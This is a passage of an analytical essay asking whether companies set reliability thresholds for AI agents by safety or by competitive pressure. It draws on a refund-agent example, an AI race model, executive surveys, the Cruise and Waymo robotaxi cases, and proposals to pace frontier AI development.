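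Lyons compares AI to hacking, which ordinary policies also covered by accident. Insurers excluded hacking about twenty years ago and built a large market in separate cyber policies. If they treat AI the same way, they may eventually charge more for agents that fail more, and the retailer could compare that price with the cost of its clerk. For now, insurance is a weak reason to expect deployers' thresholds to follow safety.

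### What deployers can observe

Deployers can observe common failures but few of the rare ones. The retailer needs 7,500 refunds without an error, or about three weeks' work, to support an error rate of 1 in 1,500. It would need 250 years to show that the agent exposes bank details in fewer than one month in 1,000.

When a deployer doesn't bear the whole loss from an agent's errors, it accepts a less reliable agent and gathers less evidence about it. A retailer that tolerates one error in 400 refunds needs a pilot of only 2,000 error-free refunds, which it can finish in under a week.

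Companies can see what their rivals adopt much more easily than how often their rivals' agents fail. Suppose 100 retailers each pilot an agent on 500 refunds. The agent fails on average once in 500 refunds, and a clerk catches 60% of failures. About 55 retailers will record no failure. If those 55 drop the clerk and say so publicly, the other 45 will see that most of their competitors manage without one. They won't hear about any resulting fraud, because nobody announces it. Some of the 45 may dismiss their own bad result as a fluke, even though they have the better evidence.

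### Waiting while a rival moves

Even a retailer that measures its agent well may be unable to act on the result. Suppose two retailers each handle 10,000 refunds a month with an agent that fails once in 500 refunds. Each retailer pays $2,000 of the cost of each of its failures. If only one of them reviews refunds, its refunds arrive later and it loses $1 of business per refund to the other.

| Who reviews | First retailer's monthly cost | Second retailer's monthly cost | Monthly loss to other people |
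|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $36,000 | $36,000 | $48,000 |
| Only the second | $30,000 | $46,000 | $84,000 |
| Neither | $40,000 | $40,000 | $120,000 |

Each retailer saves $6,000 by dropping its clerk, whatever the other does. When both drop their clerks, neither gains business, and each pays $4,000 a month more than if both had kept them. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each expects to do better by not cooperating.

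In this example, the problem arises only when the agent's failure rate is between 1 in 600 and 1 in 400. Above that range, each retailer would keep its clerk to limit its own losses, and below it, those losses are too small to justify a clerk. The effect of competition therefore depends on how many customers would leave over a slower refund, and the $1 figure used here is invented. A retailer could also reduce the problem by having its clerks clear the queue faster.

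### A model of a race to the bottom

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a much more extreme race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI.

Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

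In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of letting another team win is worth s × e. But the team has a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n).

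If μ is at least e × n, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise, safety falls as teams join the race. When μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
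|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Teams take fewer risks when they are less hostile to each other and when success depends more on skill than on cutting corners. Surprisingly, information about who is ahead makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is behind has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to be less careful.

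The model also shows that bearing the consequences of failure isn't enough to make a company careful. The winning team would lose everything in a disaster, but it still cuts its precautions because losing the race would hurt it too. So the optimist's argument can fail simply because waiting risks losing the race, even if deployers pay for all the harm they cause.

The retailer is in a much milder race. Being first doesn't win it the whole market, a rival's bad agent doesn't destroy it, and if it drops its clerk too early, it can hire one again. The race model, which has a single finish and one round of choices, fits companies that build frontier models better than companies that use them, and even for the builders, the percentages depend entirely on the assumptions.

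Askell and colleagues make weaker assumptions. They allow for a race with no end, in which companies keep competing to stay slightly ahead. They still assume that going first brings at least a moderate advantage, but they admit that it may not. A company that enters later can learn from the leader's mistakes and face clearer rules. The retailer could likewise wait a year while its rivals find out which agents pay fraudsters, then buy a better and cheaper agent.

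They also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot from selling a drug early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They answer that regulation, lawsuits and customers have made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. Companies then compete above a minimum level of safety that most people accept. For refund agents, the retailer's own losses from failures set that minimum.

### Surveys of competitive pressure

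The consultancy PwC surveyed 308 American executives in April 2025. Of these, 46% were concerned that their company might be falling behind competitors in adopting agents, and 73% expected their use of agents to give them a significant competitive advantage within a year. PwC sells help with adopting AI, and after presenting these results it tells readers there is "no excuse" to keep experimenting or waiting.

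Adoption has also moved faster than controls. In Deloitte's survey of 3,235 leaders in 24 countries, 74% expected their companies to use agents at least moderately by 2027, but only 21% had mature governance for agents, such as clear limits on what an agent may decide and records of what it did. In the Workato-sponsored survey, 72% said the benefits of agents outweigh the risks, but only 12% had risk and governance controls fully in place, according to *HBR* (Lichtenberg, 2025). In the Vanson Bourne survey that Pogorelec describes, 87% saw a gap in how their companies approve and control AI.

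Rapid adoption and weak controls support the competition view less than they appear to. A company can hurry to adopt agents and still give them very little autonomy. Only 20% of PwC's respondents trusted agents with financial transactions, and 6% in the Workato survey fully trusted them with core business processes. Weak controls could also come from optimism, small budgets or inexperience, which would exist without competitors.

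Supervision does put companies at a competitive disadvantage, though. The extra $1 in the retailer's calculation is a small example. MIT Sloan's *How to navigate the age of agentic AI* describes a survey of more than 2,000 respondents in which over a third of companies were already deploying agents and another 44% planned to. The underlying report warns that too much supervision can cancel the benefits of autonomy, while too little exposes the company to risk.

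### Testing the two predictions

If commercial thresholds follow competition, companies would loosen them when rivals give agents more autonomy, even if the agents are no better. If thresholds follow safety, companies would widen an agent's permissions when its failure rate falls and narrow them when it rises, whatever their rivals do.

Surveys record how much autonomy organizations allow agents, not how reliable an agent must be to get it, so testing whether thresholds follow safety or competition also requires some idea of how failure rates changed over the same period. The largest change in permissions on record comes from PYMNTS, a payments news and research company. Its report *From Zero to Beta* (2025) found that in August 2025, 98% of the product chiefs surveyed said they were not at all ready to give fully autonomous agents access to core systems. *Agentic AI Breaks Out of the Sandbox*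 (2026), also from PYMNTS, found that by November nearly 40% were willing to allow some autonomous access.

Agents probably didn't improve enough in three months to explain that. Even with time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, METR's latest estimate, three months of progress would cut failures on a given task by only about 40%, if the curve used earlier for time horizons holds. An agent that failed once in 500 refunds would then fail about once in 820. Only companies with thresholds between those two rates should change their minds, and a third of large companies is unlikely to have thresholds in such a narrow range.

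PYMNTS favors something close to the competition view. *Agentic AI Breaks Out of the Lab and Into the Org Chart* (2026) explains the change by saying that the disadvantages of inaction increasingly outweigh concerns about control. But the published figures don't link a company's answer to what its rivals did.

In May 2026, PYMNTS reported an apparent shift in the opposite direction. *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) says companies were using AI more widely but trusting it less to act on its own. Its figures come from PYMNTS Intelligence's *Wholesale Writes the AI Playbook* (2026). Both the rise and the fall could reflect differences in who was surveyed or what they were asked. The 2025 sector counts below are calculated from the percentages PYMNTS published.

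| | August 2025 | November 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 60 chief product officers | 60 chief product officers | 60 senior technology executives |
| Sectors | 10 technology, 23 services, 27 goods | 13 technology, 16 services, 31 goods | 60 goods |
| Subject, as PYMNTS describes it | Access to core systems for fully autonomous agents | "Meaningful autonomy", or access to directories | Authority the company would give an agent today |
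| Result | 59 refuse | 38 refuse, 22 would allow some | 55 would allow look-up only, 4 no access, 1 action with approval |

The change in the sample's mix of sectors doesn't explain the rise. With August's mix, about 38% of November's respondents would have been willing, slightly more than the 37% PYMNTS found. The rise is also unlikely to be chance, although with 60 respondents the November share could be anywhere from about 26% to 49%.

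The change in wording is a much bigger problem. PYMNTS describes the August question as one about core systems, and *Agentic AI Finds a Foothold in the Automated Enterprise* (2025) calls it "action-level access". In November, PYMNTS writes of access to "directories". An executive could refuse to let an agent change the accounts in August and agree to let it search a list of suppliers in November without trusting agents any more than before.

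The May survey makes this explanation more plausible, because it separates looking things up from acting. Only one of the 60 companies would let an agent act, even with approval, the same number that would give an agent access to core systems in August. But 56 would let an agent look things up, and if that counts as "some access", the number is far higher than in November. Depending on the definition, the answers show either no change since August or a large increase since November, but not that companies became more cautious.

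At least eight of the 22 willing companies weren't piloting or using agents in November, since only 14 of all 60 companies were. Yet a later PYMNTS article, *1 in 4 S&P 500 Companies Can Now Prove AI Pays*, says that nearly 40% of product leaders "had given" agents real access to the systems that run their businesses.

The fall from 75% to 56% in VentureBeat's surveys between July and August 2026 has similar problems, since the two surveys reached different people. If companies did become more cautious while agents improved and adoption grew, the change would need explaining under both views. One explanation consistent with the safety view is that companies had discovered failures their tests had missed. Plumb notes that the data don't establish a cause. In August, 30% of respondents chose human review as the area of reliability spending that would grow most. It was the most common answer,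 but almost the same share had chosen it in July.

PYMNTS Intelligence (2026) found in June that payments providers wanted proof before expanding their use of AI, while companies selling online software were pursuing bold experiments. We would expect this difference if thresholds follow safety and payments providers lose more when something goes wrong. But the two industries also have different regulators, customers and tasks, which could explain the difference instead.

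A better test would follow the same companies for a year or two. A researcher could ask 200 retailers every three months for the largest refund their agent may issue without human approval, the agent's measured failure rate, and the limits their closest rivals set. If a retailer raised its limit after a rival's announcement while the failure rate stayed the same, competition would be the likelier cause. If it raised the limit only after the failure rate fell, that would be much better evidence that limits follow safety than any of these surveys provide.

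### Cruise and Waymo

Self-driving taxis are a rare case where two companies competed over autonomy and the public could see some of the failures. In August 2023, California let Cruise, controlled by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at all hours.

On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars weren't safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country. In December 2024, its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion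 on it.

Waymo kept expanding, and in 2025 its own researchers reported that its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries in 56.7 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. That distance is only about a fifth of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated were needed to show that self-driving cars cause no more deaths than people do.

Cruise lost its business after a serious failure while Waymo grew, which is some evidence that commercial thresholds follow safety. But competition may have influenced Cruise's decisions before the crash. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that company insiders blamed a culture that put speed ahead of safety while Cruise was trying to beat Waymo. And a regulator stopped the cars, not customers or Cruise's own threshold.

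The retailer has no permit that a regulator could revoke, and its failures happen in private, while a taxi that drags a pedestrian down a city street leaves witnesses and video. So even if safety did outweigh competition in San Francisco, that was partly because of pressures that refund agents don't face. The comparison also covers only two companies, and General Motors gave the cost of growing the business and stronger competition as reasons for leaving.

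### Calls for outside rules on pace

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower development of the most advanced AI and stronger safety oversight. Plumb reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind then expressed support for more caution.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

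If these leaders mean what they say, their companies are in the same position as the two retailers in the table. Each would slow down if the others did too, but none wants to do so alone. Their statements are evidence against the waiting premise for companies that build models, and they come from people who know the pressure firsthand. But they are only testimony, and a chief executive can easily call for rules while the company continues at full speed.

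Critics suspect another motive. Axios reported in December, in *AI leaders beg*, that David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The worry is reasonable, because large companies can afford to comply with rules that small ones can't. If testing and assessments cost $20 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of its revenue on compliance, while one with $50 million would spend 40%.

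A rule can protect incumbents and still make AI safer, so the plan could be a good one even if the charge is true. But the charge does give lawmakers a reason to look at who would pay. They could apply the rules only above a certain level of capability, or have the government pay for the tests. The companies also can't easily solve the problem by agreeing among themselves, because an agreement between competitors to hold back could raise antitrust concerns.

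Amodei's proposals concern the training and testing of frontier models, so none of them would change the retailer's threshold, but rules for deployers could. If the law made the retailer pay the full $5,000 for each serious failure, its threshold would tighten from 1 in 400 to 1 in 1,000, even if it still lost business to faster rivals. If every retailer also had to hold refunds for the same 24 hours, and clerks finished their reviews within that time, no customer would leave for a faster rival, and the threshold would return to 1 in 1,500.
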